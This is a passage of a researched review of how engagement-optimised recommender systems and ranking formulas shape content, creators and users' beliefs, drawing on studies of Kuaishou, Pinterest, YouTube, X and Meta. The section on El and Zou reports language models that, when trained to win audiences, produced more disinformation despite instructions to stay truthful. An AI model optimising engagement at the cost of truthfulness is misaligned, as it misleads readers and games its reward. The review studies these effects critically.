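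Ben Ayed and colleagues tested the system on a video platform with 40 million users. People watched 15.81% more videos for at least ten seconds and saved 3.69% more videos than with a system that ranked each video only by predicted saves of that video. That comparison isolates the benefit of looking ahead, but it may exaggerate the gain for a company whose normal ranker already combines several predictions. The researchers report no change in diversity but give no figures. In the simulator, users hid 2.5% fewer videos, but the researchers don't report hiding for the live test.

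Matveev and colleagues extended REINFORCE to whole listening sessions, keeping up to ten of the correction ratios. They used it to train a model on a public music dataset of five billion interactions. The model's estimated reward per session was 2% higher than that of the same model trained only on tracks people had liked or played to the end. They have not tested it on live listeners, so the result does not show how a deployed recommender performs.

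#### A relationship that can last for months

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Kuaishou that optimises for rewards much further in the future. Each step is an interaction between one user and one creator, and the next step may come much later. The system raises or lowers the creator's ranking score for that user. It receives rewards when the user clicks, watches for long enough, follows the creator or sends a virtual gift.

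The recorded state includes how much the user has watched and how many gifts they have sent. Training therefore puts a value on turning a viewer into a follower, and a follower into someone who sends gifts. The researchers say they want to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" between user and creator. Of the deployed systems described here, this one comes closest to Russell's mechanism, although it cultivates attachment to a creator rather than a political opinion.

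Kuaishou's logs are too short to follow every relationship. The researchers could link an interaction to the previous one between the same two people only 47% of the time, so they trained another model to estimate the missing next state. The long-term values therefore depend partly on that model's estimates of how relationships develop.

In a test on the live streams of Kuaishou's Kwai app from July to October 2024, revenue rose by 38.6% (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 60.3%). The number of people sending gifts each week rose by only 5.4%. If all the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about 32% more. Some may have found streamers they were happier to support, and others may have spent more than they meant to, but the researchers do not report asking them.

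On Kuaishou's short-video feed, a two-month test raised weekly retention by 0.021%. Li and colleagues say this gain reflects millions of additional active users. That seems overstated, since 0.021% of 400 million daily users is 84,000, and 0.021% of a billion people would be 210,000.

#### Long-term rewards without an RL algorithm

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach that Pinterest uses for its home feed, related images, search and notifications. The researchers wanted to improve retention but found it hard to tell which recommendation had brought someone back, so they looked for behaviour within a session that predicted return visits.

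They studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and following long trails of related ones predicted this change. Light browsing across many topics was associated with a lower chance of it, once the researchers allowed for how much people had seen. But someone planning a wedding may save many images and keep coming back whatever Pinterest recommends, so only an experiment can show whether encouraging saves improves retention.

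For each recommended image, Pinterest adds up valuable actions later in the session, such as saves and downloads, giving later ones less weight. With a hypothetical discount factor of 0.9 and equal weights for both actions, a save three steps later would add 0.81 and a download five steps later 0.66, for a total of 1.47. An ordinary supervised model learns to predict this total, and the ranker includes the prediction in its score.

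This method is closer to RL than its name suggests. The model estimates how much reward will follow an image under the current recommender. Ranking by that estimate changes the recommender, and the changed recommender produces new data for the next round of training. RL researchers call this alternation policy iteration. Pinterest's version can therefore favour an image that changes what the user does later in the session, although the ranker also weighs immediate responses.

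Wang and colleagues also reward one kind of change directly, by giving double weight to training examples in which someone engaged with an image unlike their known interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users with two or more uses for Pinterest, such as recipes and home decoration, rose by 0.18%. The system receives the reward as soon as the person engages, so it doesn't need a long horizon. Pinterest chose this reward because it expects people with wider interests to keep returning. The formula would reward engagement with any unfamiliar topic, not just the new hobbies that many users may welcome.

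### How A/B testing lengthens the horizon

A/B testing is the real-world counterpart of the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues simulated. It can favour a model that changes its users even if that model was trained to optimise only for the next item. The time horizon of this selection depends on how long the tests last and what they measure.

The OneRec team ran its main tests for a week and judged them by time in the app and a seven-day measure of retention. Pinterest ran its home feed tests for three to four weeks and also tracked how many people were active each week. It sets the weights in its ranking formula outside the model's training, choosing values that improve retention without reducing immediate engagement. Both companies can therefore select models for effects that the models were not trained to produce.

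Even a small effect can be enough for a platform to adopt a change to its recommender. Kuaishou treats a change of 0.01% in its retention measure as statistically significant. If a team launched fifty changes in a year and each added 0.02%, the total gain would be about 1%. The tests would not show how much of that gain came from better recommendations and how much from changes in users' tastes or habits.

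Selecting a recommender by A/B test is much cruder than training one with reinforcement learning (RL). An A/B test compares a few versions that engineers thought worth building, whereas RL can compare millions of individual choices. A/B testing is therefore less likely than RL to find an elaborate sequence of recommendations that manipulates people, and more likely to favour a simple change, such as giving more weight to content that brings people back each evening.

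Longer tests also protect users, because they can reveal harm that early results miss. Pinterest tried penalising images that people opened for less than a second without doing anything else of value afterwards. The home feed's overall results improved at first, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less active users. Wang and colleagues found that half a second was a better threshold for this group. After they changed it, trends in daily and weekly use stayed positive for both less active and more active users in a month-long test.

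A company could weaken the incentive by moving users between versions every day, a form of Krueger and colleagues' context swapping. But this would have made the harm to Pinterest's less active users harder to detect. It would be better to keep people in stable groups and measure how their interests change, so that a rise in retention isn't the only evidence about a long-term effect.

#### When language models propose the rewards

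Companies have also begun to automate the redesign of their recommenders. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), by Google engineers, describes agents built on the company's Gemini language models that propose changes to the architecture, training methods and reward functions of YouTube's recommender. Some of the new rewards are intended to increase long-term engagement. One agent tests many ideas offline using quick proxy measures, and another tests the promising ones on live traffic using business metrics that take longer to measure. The paper reports several successful launches.

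The final check on a reward written by one agent is therefore an A/B test run by another, judged by metrics the company cares about. The test can catch a reward that looks good offline and fails with real users, but it will miss one that raises long-term engagement in a way users would regret, unless the metrics include that regret. Automation also lets a company try many more rewards than its engineers could write, which makes errors in the metrics used to choose among them more important, as Goodhart's law predicts.

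### What remains unknown about Meta, TikTok and X

X's published formula has no term for what the user will do in later sessions, so the ranking appears myopic. But the published weights don't show how X chose them. If its staff tried several sets of weights and kept the one that brought the most people back, long-term behaviour influenced the feed through that choice.

Meta's Horizon shows that Facebook had the means to use RL by 2018, but not what ranks posts on Facebook or Instagram today. Meta has sometimes judged changes by their long-term effects, as in its year-long test of notifications, but that test doesn't show how often the company runs similar ones on its feeds, or whether it puts engagement or retention first when the two conflict.

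A reward that covers a whole session would clearly be useful to TikTok, since one video leads straight into the next. But this is an inference from the app's design, and a ranker that optimises just the immediate response to each video could run the same feed.

To judge whether any of these feeds is rewarded for changing people, outsiders would need to know the training reward, its discount factor or time limit, and what the system records about the user. They would also need to know how long the company runs its A/B tests and which metrics it uses to decide on a launch. A platform could publish all of this without releasing its code or anyone's personal data.

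## How creators and generated content follow the metric

A feed can only show posts that someone has made. Optimising for engagement can therefore change the mix of content through three processes:

- *Selection*: the ranker picks different posts from the same pool.
- *Click feedback*: users click on what the ranker puts near the top, and those clicks push the same posts up in later rankings.
- *Creator response*: creators see which posts spread and change what they make.

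In this invented example, taunts at political opponents make up 10% of the posts people upload to an app in January. An operator that kept its old models and posts could separate the three processes as follows.

| Posts available | Ranking | Taunts in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| January's uploads | Newest first | 10% |
| January's uploads | Predicted engagement, before the model learns from its own feed | 20% |
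| January's uploads | Predicted engagement, after a month of clicks on that feed | 26% |
| December's uploads | The same model as in the row above | 38% |

Selection adds 10 points here, click feedback 6 and the change in uploads 12. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps, because a ranker that favours taunts also magnifies any rise in uploads of them. December's extra taunts might also come from an election campaign, so the operator would need to compare them with posts on an app that had kept its ranking unchanged.

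Audits such as the one Milli and colleagues ran on Twitter mainly measure how a ranking selects from existing posts. They compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological list of tweets from the same few weeks. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets because the engagement ranking spread them, the chronological list would contain those tweets too, and the audit's figure for anger would leave out part of the ranking's effect.

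### Clicks that become rankings

In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model click feedback on a platform that ranks news by popularity. Readers want to know an uncertain fact, such as how much good a vaccine does. Their opinions and the articles' positions both form bell curves around the truth. Readers can tell from the headline which side an article is on but have to click to learn how extreme it is. Most readers prefer articles on their own side, and higher-ranked articles get more clicks.

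After reading, some people like or share the article. They do so only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views do it more often. The platform then updates its ranking:

popularity = clicks + η × (likes and shares)

Suppose a moderate article has 60 clicks and 3 likes, and an extreme one has 40 clicks and 12 likes. With η = 0, the moderate article ranks higher. With η = 5, the extreme one leads 100 to 75. It then gets more clicks from readers who tend to click on whatever is at the top, which extends its lead.

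In Germano and colleagues' simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the article people read from 2.4 to 3.6. Their measure of polarisation, which grows as the articles read by the two sides get further apart, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform would have a reason to choose a high η.

In the model, the truth lies in the middle of public opinion, so extreme articles are inaccurate by definition. Germano and colleagues acknowledge the results may change if the truth lies far from the line dividing the two sides. The model's assumption about who likes and shares articles has better support. Germano and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Bakshy and colleagues, in which shares of political and national news clustered at the two extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. The same formula could therefore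 polarise political news without having that effect on sport or entertainment.

Germano and Gómez later worked with other researchers to test the idea on people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with American participants. Each participant saw ten articles about one event, two for each of five political leanings, clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it. They did this for gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

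In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one. People with extreme views chose articles that matched their own position about 1.5 times as often as they would have by chance, and centrists did so about twice as often. About half of the people with extreme views would have liked or shared what they read, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

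In the second experiment, 1,534 people saw rankings that changed with earlier participants' choices. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other kept separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers and gave each like or share 100 extra points. The table shows the average position of each kind of article, with 1 at the top.

| Article's leaning | Clicks only, shared list | Likes and shares rewarded, left's list | Likes and shares rewarded, right's list |
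|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

With the second version, left- and right-leaning readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist ones. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly. This shift occurred even though the pool of articles stayed the same throughout.

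The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation. The researchers ran only three rankings for each topic and version, too few for a statistical test that treats each ranking as one observation. When they grouped clicks into smaller blocks instead, the results were significant for most topics. Participants only said what they would like or share, and no friends could see their responses. The 100-point reward was extreme, so a real platform with a milder formula might see a smaller shift.

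### Why quality and bait rise together

In the earlier example of a creator who divides her effort between quality and bait, the audience responded to bait however poor the post was. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study a game in which users can refuse to read. A simple version of their model has these formulas:

user's benefit = 1 + quality − bait

engagement = quality + bait

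creator's cost = quality + γ × bait

Here γ is below 1, so bait is easier to produce than quality. Users accept any post that doesn't leave them worse off. The platform shows whichever of these posts has the most engagement, and that post's creator gets a reward of 1.

A creator can use up to 1 unit of bait without adding any quality. After that, every extra unit of bait needs another unit of quality to keep the user from leaving. For example, a post with 1.5 units of bait needs 0.5 units of quality. Creators who try harder to win add more of both, so the posts with the most bait also have the most quality.

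A rival could beat any fixed level of effort by doing slightly more. So in equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, creators vary their effort at random. With two creators, this version gives the following averages for the post the user sees.

| What the platform ranks by | Quality | Bait | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, if bait is free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
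| Engagement, if bait costs half as much as quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking does worse than random choice here because creators compete by adding bait until it cancels almost all of the user's benefit. When the platform chooses at random, creators gain nothing from bait or quality, so they make the plainest post that users will accept. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random choice is better for users whenever users are alike and a post made with no effort is worth reading. If such a post is worth nothing to users, they get no benefit under either rule. When users differ in how much bait they tolerate, engagement ranking can do better.

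Immorlica and colleagues also prove that, when users are alike, the average quality people consume falls as bait takes more effort to produce, because creators still need bait to win and have less effort left for quality. They suggest that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make the formulas easier to game. But in the table, users are slightly better off when bait takes more effort, even though quality is much lower, because when bait takes no effort, the extra quality only makes up for the extra bait.

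In the model, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when users differ enough in their tolerance for bait. Under engagement ranking, each creator then targets one small group and invests little, because there are few users to win. A company interested only in engagement might therefore gain by ranking for quality, if it could measure quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest measuring it by asking some users for feedback.

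To check whether quality and bait rise together, they used a survey in which Milli's team had asked 1,730 Twitter users about tweets. They used the tweet author's anger as a proxy for bait and the number of likes as one for quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where it was close to zero for non-political tweets. These correlations are weak. Likes are also a poor proxy for quality because they are themselves a form of engagement, and people may simply like angry tweets.

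### Creators who learn from the response

Creators can adapt to a ranking formula without understanding it. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarisation, Brady and colleagues found that moral and emotional words help political messages spread, mainly among people who already agree. In 2021, Brady, Crockett and colleagues reported that people learn from likes and shares. In 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users, those who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Two experiments with 240 people in total supported this. People also matched the level of outrage that was normal in their networks.

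Users learn what to post through reinforcement, with likes as the reward. This would happen on a chronological feed too, since friends can like posts there. Ranking by engagement strengthens the effect by showing successful posts to more people, who add more likes.

Researchers can isolate the creators' part by keeping the ranker fixed. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, did this in a simulation of AI search, where a language model ranked documents for questions about shopping, books, video games, news, debates and general web topics. Each of the 20 rounds had the same steps:

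1. The model ranks five to ten documents for each question.
2. A program finds the five features, such as length or number of headings, that best distinguish the top tenth of documents from the rest.
3. A second language model rewrites about 29% of the losing documents to make those features more like the winners', under instructions not to change the facts.

A third model scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness after every fifth round. At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to score slightly higher. After 20 rounds, this correlation was weaker in all six subjects. It fell by 0.068 on average, and for news it fell from 0.164 to 0.060. When the researchers rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features instead, the correlation for news fell by only 0.036, and for shopping and debates it rose slightly.

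One likely reason is that weaker documents had copied the look of good ones. If careful writers use more headings, headings are a useful sign of care until everyone adds them. The documents did not generally get worse or become much more alike, and those about shopping improved. In Gao and colleagues' study, the ranking signal lost what little information it had about quality, which is a milder form of Goodhart's law than a collapse in the content.

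The simulated creators saw the winning features much more clearly than real creators would, but they couldn't plan ahead. No users clicked on anything, and the ranker never retrained. On a real feed, planning, clicks and retraining would all affect the result.

### When a model makes the posts

Language models can do this learning much faster than people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. Each model wrote pairs of social media posts about news articles, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the post they preferred. The researchers then trained each model on its winning posts and, in one version, also on the readers' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

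The table gives the results for the version that included comments. Another AI model judged whether posts contained disinformation or encouraged harmful behaviour.

| Model | Wins against its untrained self | Posts with disinformation, before and after | Posts encouraging harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | 1.6%, 1.9% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

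In their summary, El and Zou highlight a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which is the result for Qwen. After training, Llama produced over a quarter less disinformation than before, but still more than Qwen. A creator's choice of model could therefore matter more than the training. Some of the errors were small. In one post about a bombing in Pakistan, a model trained with the readers' comments gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78, as in the source article.

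El and Zou tested the gains only for sales pitches with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56% of comparisons. It is unknown whether the social media posts would also do better with real readers. But a creator with a large account could run the same training on real likes and shares, and would have no reason to check for disinformation unless readers or the platform punished it.

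Automatic generation also changes which content is profitable to make. Suppose one video in a thousand earns $500 and the rest earn nothing, so the average video earns 50 cents. Nobody could make a living producing such videos by hand, but someone who can generate them for 10 cents each makes a profit by uploading thousands. The ranker finds the few that succeed, and other people copy them.

Available counts suggest that many people now do this. Most come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software and calls low-quality generated video "AI slop". In 2025, it opened a new YouTube account and looked at the first 500 short videos in the feed. Thubron reports in *More than 20% of YouTube's feed is now "AI slop," report finds* that 104 of them, or 21%, were generated. Kapwing also examined 15,000 popular channels worldwide. According to Geo News' *Key to going viral on YouTube isn't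 creativity, it's brainrot AI slop*, it found 278 that published only slop and estimated their combined income at $117 million a year. That is an average of about $420,000 per channel, though the largest probably earn most of the total.

The company found a much higher share on TikTok. It examined 10,742 videos and classed 59% of those shown to new accounts as AI slop, according to *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026). The share was highest in children's content. People had made only three of 100 videos under the hashtag #cartoonkids, according to *60% of TikTok's feed is now AI slop, report finds* (The News International, 2026).

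These figures describe what new accounts see, before the ranker has learned anything about the user. Someone with years of history may get a very different feed, and the YouTube figure comes from a single account. The counts also don't separate what the ranker selects from how creators respond to it. Slop-only channels were under 2% of the popular channels Kapwing examined, while slop made up 21% of the videos in the new account's feed. YouTube's ranker may favour generated videos, or those channels may upload far more. To find out, researchers would need the share of generated videos among all uploads.

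The evidence that creators follow the ranking is clearer. Dir.bg's *YouTube вече е залят от "AI-слоп"*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by the Guardian, describes a loose industry of people who trade tips and sell courses on making AI videos that spread. Experts quoted there call the platforms huge A/B testing machines and say creators succeed by copying what the algorithm already rewards. Many of these creators live in middle-income countries where YouTube can pay more than a local job. YouTube responded that people can use generative AI to make both good and bad videos, and that it aims to recommend good ones.

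Some companies have built feeds just for generated video, such as Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app, both launched in September 2025. The company that ranks such a feed can also control the model that makes the videos. It could train that model directly on engagement, much as El and Zou trained theirs on simulated readers' responses, and creators would no longer need to work out what the ranker rewards.

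### What a test on users leaves out

Suppose a platform tests a new formula that halves the views of clickbait on 1% of users for two weeks. A clickbait creator with a million views a month loses 5,000 views a month, or 0.5%, during the test. She won't notice, so she won't change her videos. If the platform launches the formula for everyone, she loses half her views and has a strong reason to change them.

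The test also can't detect her response if she does change, because both groups of users see videos from the same creators. In the taunts example, a test might find that taunts fill 38% of the old feed and 30% of the new one. After a full launch, creators might give up on taunts, and the share might fall to 20%. Or they might find a kind of taunt that the new formula rewards, and the share might rise to 40%.

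Supply-side drift is harder for an operator to correct than selection or click feedback. An operator can measure selection within minutes by ranking the same posts in two ways. It can measure click feedback by giving two groups of users separate rankings that learn only from their own group's clicks, as D'Ignazi and colleagues did. Creators take longer to respond, and they respond to the whole audience.

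User tests can also favour the wrong ranking rule when they compare rules on a fixed set of posts. On those posts, ranking by engagement gets at least as much engagement as any other rule if the predictions are accurate. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, a company that relied on such tests would always rank by engagement, even when ranking by quality would bring more engagement once creators had adapted.

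Longer tests don't solve the problem if they cover few users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes an experiment in which a browser extension re-ranked posts on three platforms for six months. It had 9,386 participants, far too few to affect what creators on those platforms earned. Germano and colleagues similarly argue that Meta's experiments during the 2020 American election, which changed the feed for a small share of users, can miss effects that appear only when the feed changes for everyone, as it did in Facebook's 2018 ranking change. That is a good reason to treat the experiments as incomplete, but it doesn't show that the missing effects are large or harmful.

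An operator could test creators instead by applying the new formula only to posts from a random half of them. But the two halves compete for the same places in the feed. If clickbait from one half loses views, the other half gains them, so the comparison exaggerates the effect. Creators in one half also copy those in the other.

Launching the formula in a whole country avoids much of this, because most creators there would have most of their audience under the new formula. It works best for local news and politics. It would be much less informative about generated video, whose makers often serve an international audience. Thubron reports that the most-subscribed slop channel in Kapwing's count is in the United States and publishes in Spanish. If YouTube changed its formula only in Spain, that channel might lose some viewers there and carry on as before.

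## Whether feeds change what people believe

A feed can fill up with political taunts without making anyone more partisan, because people may scroll past the taunts or read them without changing their minds. To show that feeds persuade, researchers need evidence that what a feed showed changed people's beliefs, attitudes or priorities (a persuasive effect). Many studies cited on this question did not measure such changes.

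Suppose a woman has no strong views on immigration, and her app starts ranking her feed by engagement. If posts about the border go from two in every fifty to six, her *exposure* has changed. If she stops to read them, her *attention* has changed too. Her *taste* would change if she started looking for such posts or following the people who write them. Her *beliefs* would change if she came to think differently about immigration, or to rank it higher among the country's problems.

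What people see in a feed can change while their tastes and beliefs stay the same. For example, if Epstein and colleagues are right about replies on X, people who argue with posts they dislike end up seeing more such posts.

### What a higher place in the feed does

Twitter ran the largest experiment on what feeds show people, keeping nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed for comparison. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that the ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied, but the experiment did not measure whether users' beliefs changed.

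In *The Ranking Effect*, a study of attention, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular page, each with ten posts, and asked which posts they would like to read more about. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40%. Yet people rated the lower-placed posts as no less relevant, trustworthy or well made, and they rarely gave position as a reason for their choice. Earlier research on search engines, by contrast, had found that a result's rank can affect how credible people think it is.

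Showing posts to more readers may be enough to change what people believe. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 participants, in which simple changes to how posts were sampled and ranked affected what participants believed. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (University of Copenhagen) lists the experiment's five rankings. One was random, and the others favoured posts with the most engagement, posts that the reader's own political side approved of, posts that both liberals and conservatives approved of (bridging-based ranking), and posts likely to make the group's beliefs more accurate.

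Ranking can therefore change beliefs in a controlled setting. This is harder to test on a real platform, where people also have friends, newspapers and settled opinions. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarization, found that studies of redesigned systems mainly report changes in what users see, and less often a matching fall in polarization.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

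Gauthier and colleagues measured beliefs on a live platform. In July 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed, and paid them to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second.

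The table shows the difference in percentage points between people who switched and those who didn't, with 95% confidence intervals for switching on. None of the differences for switching off was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
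| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

Several of these intervals come close to zero, so any single row warrants caution. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. That would take a median user to about the 55th percentile.

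If switching off had undone this effect, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD, but it rose by 0.02 SD. A rough calculation from the published P value gives an interval of −0.03 to 0.06 SD for this change. The largest plausible fall from switching off is therefore smaller than the smallest plausible rise from switching on, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment also measured party allegiance and affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. A combined score for the two changed by less than 0.01 SD in either direction. Views on current events shifted mainly among Republicans and Independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably. The algorithm evidently made some people's opinions more conservative without making them feel more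 Republican or more hostile to Democrats.

#### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with what the algorithm shows. They collected the first hundred posts in the chronological and algorithmic feeds of several hundred users. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%) and of conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%). The share of liberal posts was only slightly larger (33.0%, compared with 32.0%).

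Some users then follow the activists they have come across this way, and a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows. After people switched the algorithm on, the chronological feed they would have seen contained 9 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The researchers found no such difference before the experiment. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed had presumably followed such accounts years earlier, so they still saw those accounts when they went back to chronological order. In a smaller sample of 599 users, the share of conservative posts rose when the algorithm was switched on and did not change significantly when it was switched off.

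This would explain the asymmetry, because switching off the algorithm didn't remove the conservative posts. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the main result. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. A rise of 3.7 percentage points in those who followed any conservative account comes to about ten people. More people than that changed their views, so these new followers can't account for the whole shift. The algorithm's own selection, which everyone in the group also saw for seven weeks, could account for the rest.

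A larger gap is that nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off. The claim that its effects last combines results from two groups who had chosen different settings beforehand. Those on the chronological feed were a little older, better educated and keener on news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also have differed in traits the researchers couldn't measure, such as a wish for control. Researchers could test the explanation directly by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of them.

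If Gauthier and colleagues are right, an operator can't correct a persuasive effect just by withdrawing the ranking that caused it. The operator would also have to deal with the list of accounts each person follows, because the effect would persist through that list.

### The 2020 election experiments

Before the X study, the best-known evidence came from Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, Guess and colleagues reported an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election, moving users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments on Meta's platforms, including one that removed reshared posts from the feed, also found no effect on opinions.

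Bagchi and colleagues later argued in a letter to Science that Meta had emergency ranking measures in force around the election, which reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed. If so, the comparison group in the main experiment saw less misinformation than usual, and the experiment can't show what the ordinary algorithm would have done. An effect would also have been harder to find, because the measures left less for a chronological feed to improve.

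The objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. The two feeds still differed enough to change both political content and engagement. Emergency measures in 2020 also can't explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect on X in 2023. The more general explanation is that Guess and colleagues only moved people from the algorithm to chronological order, and the X experiment found no effect in that direction either. Most of their participants would have spent years following accounts and joining groups that the algorithm had shown them.

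Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. Another, from the 2020 election, found that leaving reduced net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But someone who leaves Facebook also loses their friends' posts, their groups and the advertisements, and gets back the time they spent there, so these results can't be attributed to ranking.

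### Changing how much hostility people see

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Their browser extension re-ranked people's For You feed on X as they opened it, without X's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four features, about a tenth of the average feed, counted as hostile.

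The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during the American election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds for a week. For others, it added hostile posts that matched their politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had a comparison group with an unaltered feed. People rated their warmth towards the other party and their anger on scales from 0 to 100.

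| | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Feelings moved in opposite directions when exposure rose and when it fell, so it is hard to attribute the results to the extension itself. Most people (74%) also said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for. However, the intervals are wide, and the gain in warmth measured afterwards could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points.

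Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. But they asked their last questions the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a month. The effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared when they asked those questions.

Warmth shifted by similar amounts in the two groups, although their exposure changed by very different amounts. Pushing hostile posts down removed about ten posts in every hundred, while adding them increased the total by two or three. The estimates are too imprecise to show that added posts have more effect, but they might, because they came from other people's feeds and may have been less familiar. The first few hostile posts of the day may also have more effect than the twentieth.

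Milli and colleagues also found in their Twitter audit that tweets chosen by the engagement ranking made people feel worse about the other side immediately after reading them. Piccardi's experiment shows that such a feeling can still be measurable the next day.

### YouTube and viewers' own choices

Critics of YouTube say its recommendations create filter bubbles, in which people get more of what they have already watched, and rabbit holes, in which each video is more extreme than the last. Both claims are hard to test because viewers choose what to click, so a viewing history full of extreme videos may reflect the viewer, the recommender or both.

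Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) separated the recommender's influence from viewers' own choices by using bots, automated accounts that watch videos by a fixed rule. They gave the bots the viewing histories of real people and then had some of them switch to moderate videos. According to Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the extreme history. This suggests that viewers who keep getting extreme videos do so partly because of what they choose to watch. The experiment measured only exposure, since bots have no beliefs to change.

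Other researchers using bots have reached less reassuring conclusions. In a study mentioned by Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 bots and argued that YouTube steers right-wing users towards ideologically extreme videos. In a separate study, Haroon's group found a slight rise in extremity as its bots followed successive recommendations.

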